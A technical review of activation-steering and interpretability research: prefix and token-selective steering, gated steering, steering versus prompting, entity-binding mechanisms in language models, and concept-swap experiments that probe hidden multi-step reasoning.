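In Prefix Steering, Zhu and Zhu edit one or a few positions, starting at the last prompt token, and then let the model continue without further edits. They use ordinary difference-of-means vectors and two kinds of edit: addition and COAST, a rotation that limits changes to other features.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three tasks were to refuse harmful requests, write with positive sentiment and be polite. The other two were to give the final answer to maths problems in a LaTeX box or in plain text. The researchers measured lost ability with a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning for the first three tasks, and with accuracy on the maths problems for the other two. They chose the layer and steering strength that gave the most control while keeping at least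 80% of the unsteered model's ability.

Editing one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole response, and it harmed the model's abilities less. Editing five tokens usually gave more control than editing one but harmed abilities more. On OLMo 3 7B, increasing the steering strength partly made up for editing fewer tokens. When the edit covered the whole response, increasing the strength improved safety only slightly and greatly reduced the model's abilities.

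Part of the edit's lasting effect could come from the response's opening words. In one example, a user asked how to synthesise a dangerous opioid. After a single edit at the last prompt token, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. Once "Sorry" is in the text, a refusal follows naturally. The maths tasks are harder to explain this way, because the edit changed how the model wrote its answer after long reasoning.

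Later tokens can also keep attending to the edited token throughout the response. Zhu and Zhu didn't separate this influence from that of the generated words. A researcher could separate them by keeping the words the steered model wrote but restoring the original activations at the edited token. If the response still continued in plain text, the words alone would be enough to sustain the effect.

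Other methods weaken the edit gradually or adjust its strength at each token. One adaptive method compares the model's next-token predictions with and without steering, and steers more strongly where they differ more. These methods gave stronger control in several settings, but they didn't consistently outperform short-prefix edits on both control and ability.

### Choosing tokens at random

If a few edits at the start can be enough, many of the later ones may be redundant. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested this by leaving the choice of tokens to chance. At each token they add the steering vector with probability $p$:

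$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,\hat v,\qquad m_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They built each direction from sparse autoencoder features and used the directions to reduce toxicity or induce fear or sadness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For the main comparison, they chose the steering strength while steering every token, then kept it fixed as they varied $p$.

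On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect, which is close to proportional, so the remaining edits were less redundant than for toxicity. On Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. When the researchers tuned the strength separately for each $p$, the best strength was higher when they steered fewer tokens, in line with the trade-off Zhu and Zhu derived.

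A second version flips one coin per text to decide whether to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none. At $p=0.5$, a separate flip for each token induced about twice as much fear in Llama as the 32-token version did. But with one flip per text, half the texts receive no steering, which alone halves the average effect, so the result doesn't show that early tokens matter less. The block also starts at the beginning of the prompt, whereas Prefix Steering starts at the end of the prompt.

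### Choosing tokens by their activations

Choosing tokens at random gives a baseline for methods that try to pick better ones. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods. Each used the same direction, layer and strength and could steer the same share of tokens, so only the choice of tokens differed.

The simpler of their two methods measures each activation's projection onto the target direction and steers the tokens where it is lowest. These tokens are furthest from the desired behaviour, while tokens already close to it stay as they are. The second method also takes the course of the text so far into account. Let $s_t$ be the projection in standard deviations from its usual value. With the default settings, the method computes

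$$e_t=0.75-s_t,\qquad \bar e_t=0.8\,\bar e_{t-1}+0.2\,e_t,\qquad p_t=p_0+e_t+0.2\,\bar e_t$$

The method then steers token $t$ with probability $p_t$, limited to between 0 and 1. The error $e_t$ is how far the current token falls short of the target, and $\bar e_t$ is the running average of this error over roughly the last five tokens. Text that has fallen short of the target for a while therefore gets more steering than text that falls short only briefly. The researchers tune $p_0$ so that the method steers the intended share of tokens.

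At the smallest budgets, both methods changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or choosing those where the model was most uncertain. The differences shrank at larger budgets, since every method ends up steering nearly all the tokens. The choice of tokens also affected quality. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B following ordinary instructions while it was steered away from toxicity. Two language models judged how often the steered response was better than the unsteered one.

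| Tokens steered | Preferred, GPT-5 mini | Preferred, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.0 |
| Random half | 50.1% | 52.3% | 30.2 |
| Most uncertain half | 54.0% | 54.0% | 28.1 |
| Least aligned half | 57.1% | 56.4% | 24.5 |
| Half, using the running average | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |
| All | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |

Steering towards fear interfered more with following instructions. When half the tokens were steered, both judges preferred the unsteered response more often than not, whichever method chose the tokens.

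The running average adds little at these settings. If alignment stays half a standard deviation below the target, the two error terms raise the steering probability by 0.60. If alignment alternates between half a standard deviation below and above, they raise it by 0.51 at the low tokens. Results on Gemma, where the parts were tested separately and half the tokens were again steered, are consistent with this. Toxicity fell by 0.12 when tokens were chosen at random, 0.15 with the running average alone, 0.21 with the current error alone and 0.24 with both. Results varied by about 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, so the current error clearly helps, but the benefit of the running average is less certain.

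Eshraghi and colleagues also proved that the feedback is stable, so the steering won't oscillate or drift without limit, if alignment responds linearly to each edit and the settings stay within a certain range. The proof relies on these simplifying assumptions, and they tested only two fairly small language models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

### Varying the strength at each token

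A gate can also set a strength between zero and one for each token instead of choosing whether to steer it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe a gate that works with any steering method. If $T$ is the edit, the gated version is

$$h_t'=(1-g_t)\,h_t+g_t\,T(h_t)$$

The gate $g_t$ is the output of a logistic classifier that estimates the probability that the activation comes from text with the unwanted behaviour. The researchers train one classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They don't know which words make a sentence toxic, so they train each classifier on the average activation of each sentence and then apply it to single tokens.

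The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs with and without the gate. The LinEAS method learns a separate scaling and shift for each number in the activation.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means, gated | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS, gated | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

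For each row, the researchers chose the overall strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping perplexity and knowledge-test accuracy close to the original model's. The gated and ungated versions could therefore use different strengths. Because the gate leaves harmless tokens alone, it may allow stronger edits at toxic ones for the same loss in general performance, so these results reflect both token choice and strength.

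The researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxicity, and towards refusing to discuss them. Given an unrelated fairy-tale opening, the model wrote about programming under ungated difference-of-means steering, but continued the story under gated steering at twice the strength. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, gated steering removed the bananas, but the model wrote confused text about files and numbers instead of refusing.

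*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* learns the gates and steering vectors together. For attributes $k$ such as truthfulness, toxicity and bias, its edit is

$$h_t'=h_t+\sum_k \sigma(w_k\cdot h_t+b_k)\,\theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the steering vector for attribute $k$, and $\sigma$ keeps its gate's value between 0 and 1. The method then restores the activation's original length. Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones. It also penalises the gates for opening on activations that are already desirable, and for opening more than necessary on the others. Adding the second penalty to the basic objective raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 53.8% to 56.7%, more than any other single addition.

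The paper also compares ways of choosing tokens. On the truthfulness test, accuracy was 54.4% with random tokens, 56.1% with the last token, 58.1% with all tokens and 61.9% with the learned gates. These results are supposedly all from Llama, but the unsteered accuracy of 54.1% is Qwen2.5-7B's score elsewhere in the paper, while 61.9% is the learned method's score on Llama. On two of the three datasets, the figures for editing all tokens also equal those of another steering method on Qwen. The comparison therefore seems to mix results from different models, and possibly from different vectors, so it doesn't establish how much the gates contribute. The matched-budget tests are much better evidence that choosing the right tokens matters.

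### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is an alternative to all these methods that needs no access to activations. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that prompting controlled concepts better than the steering methods they tested on AxBench. Zhu and Zhu suggest that this may be partly because a prompt acts only through the initial context, while ordinary steering disturbs the computation at every generated token.

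In their own tests, neither prompting nor steering was better across all tasks. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. The two answer-format tasks are otherwise nearly identical, so the difference between them may arise because models already tend to box mathematical answers. A prompt asking for a box would reinforce that habit, while one asking for plain text would have to overcome it. The prompts were short, though, and more detailed ones might have done better. The sentiment prompt, for example, only told the model to respond with clearly positive sentiment.

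In the coin-flip study, Eshraghi and colleagues wrote more elaborate prompts, but random steering still overtook them in five of six combinations of model and task, all except sadness in Gemma. In the follow-up study, they refined the prompts on separate test data, and their two methods of choosing tokens again did better except at the smallest budgets. But a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions is a poor test of prompting. When prompted to continue a sentence about basketball sadly, one such model instead wrote about a boy with a perfect maths score and very proud parents.

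Steering and prompting can work together, as they did in Braun and colleagues' summaries. On a test of social bias, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.5% with solved examples in the prompt, 60.3% with the learned gates and vectors of *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, and 63.5% with both. On the truthfulness and toxicity tests, adding the examples to the steered model raised its scores by less than one percentage point.

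## Which concept belongs to which entity

Choosing the right token gets harder when a text describes more than one person. "Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome" contains the concepts Ann, Bob, Paris and Rome. If a model represented the sentence as a plain sum of their directions, swapping the two cities would give the same vector. To answer "Where does Bob live?", the model needs some record of which city goes with which person. That record must be in the activations, not the weights, because the pairing is new in each text. Researchers can therefore change it by editing the activations.

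### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives a matching tag to each person and city that belong together. Ann and Paris might get tag 1, and Bob and Rome tag 2. To find out where Bob lives, the model looks for the city with Bob's tag. On this account the tag is a vector that the model adds to the content. For an entity $e$ and an attribute $a$ in pair $k$, the activations are

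$$h_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ give the content, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the binding vectors for pair $k$. The two vectors can differ, as long as later layers can match them to each other.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B with texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They edited a token at all layers at once and kept the activations at the text's other tokens fixed. When they replaced the activations at "France" with those of the first country in another text, the answer for Alice changed to fit the new country, but Bob's did not. The account predicts this because the new activations had different content but should have had the same tag. They also altered the position encoding so that the two names appeared to have traded places. The answers hardly changed, which means the tag isn't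 simply the token's location.

The most direct test swapped the tags and left the content unchanged. Averaging the second country's activation minus the first's over 500 samples removes the dependence on particular countries and leaves $\Delta_A = b_A(2) - b_A(1)$. Adding $\Delta_A$ to the first country's activation and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. The same procedure works for names. The table shows how often the model's answers still fitted the original text.

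| Edit | Prediction | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original answers | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | Answers trade places | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | Answers trade places | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | Original answers return | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | No change | 97–98% | 100% |

If the edits had merely damaged the activations, making both should have done more harm than making one. Instead, the original answers came back.

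The tags also work in texts other than those they came from. With three pairs per text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between tags with differences measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with differences from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with differences from the original task and 33% for guessing. But they found a question-answering task that the model solved without such tags.

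Models don't always learn exchangeable tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences with the pattern "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should continue with "tall". In networks trained on varied data, exchanging the tags always produced the other attribute. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it did so 23% of the time. The rate was 44% when each token was always an entity or always an attribute during training. The test prompts reversed those roles, however, so the model may have failed only because the input was unfamiliar. Networks without attention also learned exchangeable tags.

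### Looking up the tagged word

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses such tags to find an answer. In one story given to Llama-3-70B, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes hers contains. The tags are ordering IDs, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second.

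In a lookback, the model keeps two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside information the model may need, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at the later token where the model uses the payload. Attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload forward. The model answers the question with two lookbacks. The first uses the tags for Carla and her container to find the tag of the right drink, and the second uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee".

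To separate the pointer from the payload, Prakash and colleagues ran a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, in which the answer was "tea". They then copied the activation at the final colon into the original run. When they copied it at layer 56 or above, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the word. When they copied it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied activation pointed to the first drink, and the model looked up the first drink in the original story.

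They also swapped the order tags on the drinks. They ran the story with its two sentences reversed, then copied the activation at each drink to the same drink in the original run. This kept the words the same and changed only their order information. At layers 33 to 38, the swap changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

### Order, content or a direct pointer

Those stories had only two characters. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone is not enough to match each entity to its concept. In a short version of their test, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea in the original text, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token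 from the second run into the first, just before the model looks up the answer. The new answer depends on what that activation refers to.

| Mechanism | What the activation refers to | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The group containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | pie |

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the order signal there seems present but imprecise. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same contrast between the edges and the middle in this model.

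For groups in the middle, the other mechanism the model uses depends on where the answer appears within its group. If the question is "What does Ann love?", the answer comes after the name, so the activation at "ale" can include information about Ann, and the lexical mechanism dominates. If the question is "Who loves ale?", the activation at "Ann" can't contain anything about ale, which comes later. The model must first identify the answer word and then search for it, so it relies on the reflexive mechanism.

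A reflexive pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the second text's answer "cod", a word missing from the original text. Copying the activation from the second text to the original just before the lookup didn't make the model output "cod", because the original text had no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Copying it one layer later did make the model output "cod".

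They combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probability of each possible answer. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, its predictions scored about 0.95, while exact order alone scored 0.44. A blurred order signal alone scored about 0.76, so some of the gap comes from treating order as exact. The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With long stretches of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the order signal became more blurred.

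Order and content also occupy different parts of the keys that attention uses to choose tokens. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found that in the relevant heads of Llama 3.1 8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions and content nine or ten. Swapping either part between two tokens' keys moved some of the attention to the other token, and swapping both moved most of it. They measured attention, not the model's answers, but the result suggests that changing only the order tag may leave a competing content signal in place.

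A person can also have several attributes. If José was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, a tag for José doesn't distinguish his birthplace from his current home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found tags with two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. In a plane through the activation space of Llama 3 8B, the attributes formed a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation. Moving the activation at "Berlin" out of its cell made the model less likely to answer "Berlin" when asked where José lives. Similar changes along random directions had little effect on accuracy.

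### When the text changes the pairing

Some texts change which entity has what. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap the contents. The model seems to leave the stored tags unchanged when it reads the instruction, and to redirect the lookup when the question arrives. Asked about Box R, it retrieves "sock" from the place where the text first mentioned it. Changing what Box R holds after the swap would therefore mean editing the activations at the word "sock".

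They also edited the tags in the queries and keys of a group of attention heads that direct the lookup. For Gemma 2 9B, the table shows how far each edit moved attention and the answer towards the other object, both on logarithmic scales.

| Tags edited | Attention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the last token | 2.66 | 4.25 |
| Keys at the boxes | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| Keys at the objects | 2.25 | 4.35 |
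| Query and all these keys | −0.12 | 1.57 |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |

Editing the box keys redirected attention without changing the answer, so a shift in attention does not by itself show that an edit worked. Editing the query and keys together cancelled the shift in attention, though some effect on the answer remained. Feng and Steinhardt found a similar cancellation when they exchanged both sets of tags. In two Llama models, editing the query changed the answer no more than a random direction did, while editing the object keys still worked. All the effects were small in Gemma 3 12B.

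Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, likewise found no updated record of what each box contains. At the last token of a prompt about seven boxes, probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for which box held each mentioned object were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing. An instruction to remove an object adds a tag that suppresses that object in every box. The model may therefore leave out an object that should still be there, and cancelling the tag partly fixes such errors.

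### Contents and roles

The additive tags work because Paris and Rome have separate tokens. A full stop that summarises the whole sentence has only one activation, and adding everything together there would lose the pairing again:

$$f(\text{Paris})+b(1)+f(\text{Rome})+b(2) = f(\text{Rome})+b(1)+f(\text{Paris})+b(2)$$

Zhang and McCoy argue that models solve this by multiplying instead of adding. In their filler-role view, each content, or filler, has a vector $f_i$ and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector $r_i$. The activation is

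$$h = b + W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\,r_i^{\top}\Big) = b + \sum_i M_{r_i} f_i$$

The product $f_i r_i^{\top}$ is a matrix, vec lists its entries as one vector, and $W$ maps that vector into activation space. For a given role, these steps together multiply the filler by a matrix $M_{r_i}$.

Suppose Paris is (1,0) and Rome is (0,1), and the roles "Ann's city" and "Bob's city" are also (1,0) and (0,1). The two sentences then give different matrices:

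$$\text{Ann in Paris, Bob in Rome: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Ann in Rome, Bob in Paris: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either matrix by Ann's role vector picks out its first column, which is Ann's city. This step, called unbinding, can recover every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent.

Replacing one filler with another changes the activation by $M_r(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})$, which depends on the role $r$. A direction for "linguist" found in subjects may therefore not work for objects.

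Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained over 60% of the variance in the full stop's activation in three language models. They also used it to construct activation patches that replaced the subject, without running the model on the sentence with the new subject. Across layers and tokens, the effects of these patches correlated with those of ordinary patches at $r$ above 0.999.

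The patching result doesn't show that multiplication is necessary, because with one sentence template, a plain sum could do as well by treating "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" as unrelated concepts. The sum would need 159 directions for these sentences, while the filler-role formula needs 82 fillers and three roles. In an exploratory test, the formula also worked for combinations left out of its training data, which is better evidence that roles share fillers.

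### Choosing what to edit

For the sentence about Ann and Bob, these accounts suggest different edits for different goals.

| Goal | Edit |
|---|---|
| Move Ann to Berlin and leave Bob in Rome | Replace Paris with Berlin at "Paris" and keep the tag |
| Exchange the two cities | Exchange the tags on the cities or on the names, but not both |
| Make a question about Ann return Bob's city | Change the pointer at the last token before the lookup |
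| Change Ann's city in a summary of the whole sentence | Replace "Paris as Ann's city", not Paris in general |

Adding a Berlin direction at every token would achieve none of these, because it doesn't distinguish Ann from Bob. A tag may also extend beyond a single token. Feng and Steinhardt found that the token after a name contained the name's tag too, so they edited both positions.

Sometimes an edit has to change both copies of a tag. In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed a story so that one character could see what the other was doing, which should change the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Copying activations at the sentence about visibility worked at layers 10 to 23, and copying those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither edit worked alone, because the address no longer matched the pointer. Copying both sets together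 worked at every layer from about 10 upwards.

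## What concept swaps reveal about reasoning inside the model

Some questions require a step that the model never writes down. Swapping the concept at that step tests whether the answer depends on that concept. Most of the evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". "Spider" appears in the J-lens readout in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" at every token and left the rest of each activation unchanged, the model answered "6".

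A second case involves planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the readout already contained "fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the end of the line to "morning light". The model seems to use the planned rhyme to choose the words that lead up to it, because the edit also changed "coming" to "morning". If the edit had only made "light" more likely at the end of the line, the word before it would be expected to stay the same.

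A third prompt gives a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, and states that the last outcome made the model happy or sad. It then instructs the model to consider whether to repeat or switch and to answer with one letter. The prompt names both strategies, but at its final full stop the readout mainly contains words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these concepts reversed the choice in both directions. Nanda finds this case particularly convincing because representing a strategy at a full stop would be of little use to a model that was only predicting the next token.

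### Fifty two-step questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested how often such swaps work, using 50 factual questions with a known intermediate concept. For each question, they replaced that concept with a random one from the same category, such as one animal with another. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With so few questions, the gap between the models is only weak evidence that larger models are easier to edit.

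A successful swap has a less interesting explanation, which is that the direction for the intermediate concept already contains some of the answer. Exchanging two coefficients changes the activation by

$$\Delta h = (c_{\text{spider}}-c_{\text{ant}})\,(v_{\text{ant}}-v_{\text{spider}})$$

so its projection onto the direction for "6" changes by

$$(c_{\text{spider}}-c_{\text{ant}})\,(v_{\text{ant}}\cdot v_6-v_{\text{spider}}\cdot v_6)$$

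Suppose the coefficients are 3 for "spider" and 0 for "ant", and the direction for "6" has an overlap of 0.3 with the one for "ant" and 0.1 with the one for "spider". The swap then raises the projection onto "6" by 0.6 before any later layer computes how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping intermediate concepts works only by bringing in part of the answer. They swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers themselves over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. If this explanation were right, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the swap of intermediate concepts took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 points on the 100-point depth scale, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

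The comparison covers only questions where the swap succeeded. It also depends on the J-lens finding usable directions for answers as early as for intermediate concepts. Otherwise, an answer could be present in earlier layers where the answer swap can't change it.

Nanda considers a subtler version of the objection. For the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might reach Paris by combining a general "Frenchness" direction with a direction for "is a capital city". It would use both in parallel instead of first identifying the country and then looking up its capital. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness. But if the model worked this way, swapping Paris should work about as well as swapping France at the same layers. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely in Claude, because swapping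 the intermediate concept (here, France) worked much better in the middle layers.

Nanda's replication on Qwen gave a different result, with swapping the answer always working better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that these easy questions contained many pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are related in a simple way. That would make the rival explanation at least partly right for Qwen, so a successful swap in a new model needs its own timing test.

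The evidence that models use English as an intermediate language has a similar weakness. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its readout included the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Swapping the two English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". But Nanda expects the directions for a word in two languages to overlap substantially. If they do, the English swap would also edit the Chinese word directly. He replicated the effect on foreign-language prompts in Qwen, but that doesn't establish its cause.

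### Arithmetic with several hidden steps

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because each intermediate number has a definite place in the calculation. Opus 4.5 correctly answers "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, the top entry in the J-lens readout becomes 21 around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues checked these depths without using the J-lens. To replace 21 with another number, they averaged activations over many prompts where the first sum was that number, subtracted the average for prompts where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. The edit changed the answer around layer 71 but had no effect much earlier or later. Replacing 42 the same way worked around layer 79, and replacing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda thinks the two methods' agreement on the layers rules out many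 ways the result could be spurious, though the sampling of layers may again make the steps look sharper than they are.

They also swapped J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 on the same sum, at every token in the upper half of the layers.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | Becomes the top prediction |
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top prediction |
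| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | Becomes the top prediction |
| 7 for another number | Depends on the number | Much more likely, but 49 stays on top |
| 4 or 17 for another number | Depends on the number | Almost none |

The first two rows are hard to explain as a push towards a particular output, because both swaps insert 63 but the answers differ. They differ because the model still has to double the number in only one case. The third row suggests that the model combines the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation, doubling. The last row suggests that the model computes 4 + 17 in a form that these directions don't capture.

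### One swap for sixteen questions

If the model has a general representation of France, the same swap should work whatever the question is about. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts asking for France's capital, language and continent, among other things, and replaced France with China in the model's activations the same way each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent, which a direction that only made "Paris" more likely could not have caused.

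These prompts belong to the set of 192 swaps described earlier, which covers four questions for each of four kinds of concept. The even exchange succeeded in 76 of the swaps, but its success varied widely by kind of concept. Swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none of 48. Most of the other 34 successes were swaps of months, and the rest were swaps of animals.

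After most failed swaps, the model still gave the original answer, but the new one often appeared lower in its list of predictions. The edit had apparently moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough, which would explain why doubling the change helped. Even with the doubled change, 91 trials still failed.

Number words also had the weakest J-lens directions before the edit, and Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of a number may have a different direction from the J-lens direction for the word. Either explanation fits the arithmetic results, where numbers given in the prompt were also hard to change but numbers the model had computed were easy to change.

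Some swaps certainly fail because of a mismatch between concepts and tokens. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, Claude answers "Russian". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, doesn't change the answer. Swapping the template-lens directions for the whole names changes it to "German", and the reverse swap works on a question about Beethoven. Across 59 pairs of multi-token concepts, template-lens swaps succeeded much more often than J-lens swaps.

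### Concepts that surface when the model is asked

In the experiments so far, the model used the concept in a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model can report a concept it isn't using for anything else. They told it to think of an item from one of fourteen categories and then name it. When it had picked soccer, they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token, and it answered that it had been thinking of rugby. In the larger test, they used only replacements outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap usually moved the replacement near the top of the ranking. Nanda found a similar but weaker effect in Qwen.

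A better test separates the edit from the report, since it isn't very surprising that a model says "rugby" just after an edit that promotes "Rugby". In one such test, the user's message warns the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and asks it to report any it detects. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected one, its top prediction for the thought was "elephant". They had not implanted that concept, but the word was prominent in the J-lens readout at the comma after "If so" in the user's message, so they suspected that the model was drawing its answer from that position.

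The researchers then added a single J-lens direction to the activations throughout the user's message and left the reply unedited. When they added the direction for "lightning", the model reported detecting lightning. It used the word only at the point where it had to name a thought, so the edit had not simply made the word more likely throughout the reply. Across 100 concepts, the model named the added concept in most trials.

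The concept has to get from the user's message to the reply through attention, and it seems to travel mostly through a small set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads whose weights copy J-lens directions strongly and faithfully, and switched off the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. The model then reported an added concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off as many randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't lower the rate. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the top prediction at only 5% of tokens, compared with 2% for the random heads.

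### Splitting a concept vector in two

These experiments don't show that J-lens directions are special, because some other direction that represents rugby might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the J-lens and split each one into two parts. The J-space part is the sum of a few J-lens directions that best approximates the vector, and the remainder is the rest of the vector. They then repeated the swaps with each part separately.

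For verbal reports, they used the vectors built from "Tell me about" prompts. The J-space part of these vectors contains only about 6 to 7% of their squared length. Two-step questions required vectors for unstated concepts, so they collected prompts that imply the same concept through different clues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the activations for each concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vectors, a sum of 25 J-lens directions, typically explained 10 to 15% of the variance.

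Swapping the remainder could still work through the J-space, because later layers might detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. The researchers therefore also ran the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run. The table shows how often each swap succeeded. A swap counted as successful if the new item reached the model's top five predictions for reports, or if the new answer ranked first for the 90 two-step questions.

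| Swap | Verbal report | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The large gap for verbal reports is partly expected, since the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says. The researchers also scaled all the edits in that test to the same size, which gives the J-space part more weight than it has in an actual concept vector, where the remainder is almost four times as long. But size doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the test with added thoughts, the remainder rarely led to a report even at several times the strength.

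The result is more informative for two-step questions, because the concept never appears in the output. Swapping the J-space part worked as well as swapping along the J-lens directions themselves, while swapping the much larger remainder worked less than half as well. In the final row, the J-space part is held fixed, so it still contains the original concept. If the question involves China and the edit changes only the remainder to France, the J-space part still represents China while the remainder represents France. The model nearly always gives the answer for China. This suggests that the J-space part determines the answer when the two parts conflict, but it doesn't show that the remainder would be useless if the J-space part were missing.

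An informal experiment on another model also suggests that a concept vector's remainder, the part outside the J-space, can matter for some purposes even when the model can't report it. *Pranav Viswanath's Shortform* describes splitting vectors for concepts such as secrecy and democracy and adding the parts separately to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model immediately reported the J-space part but not the remainder. The remainder still influenced its behaviour, and a natural-language autoencoder, a model that describes activations in sentences, could identify the concept from it.

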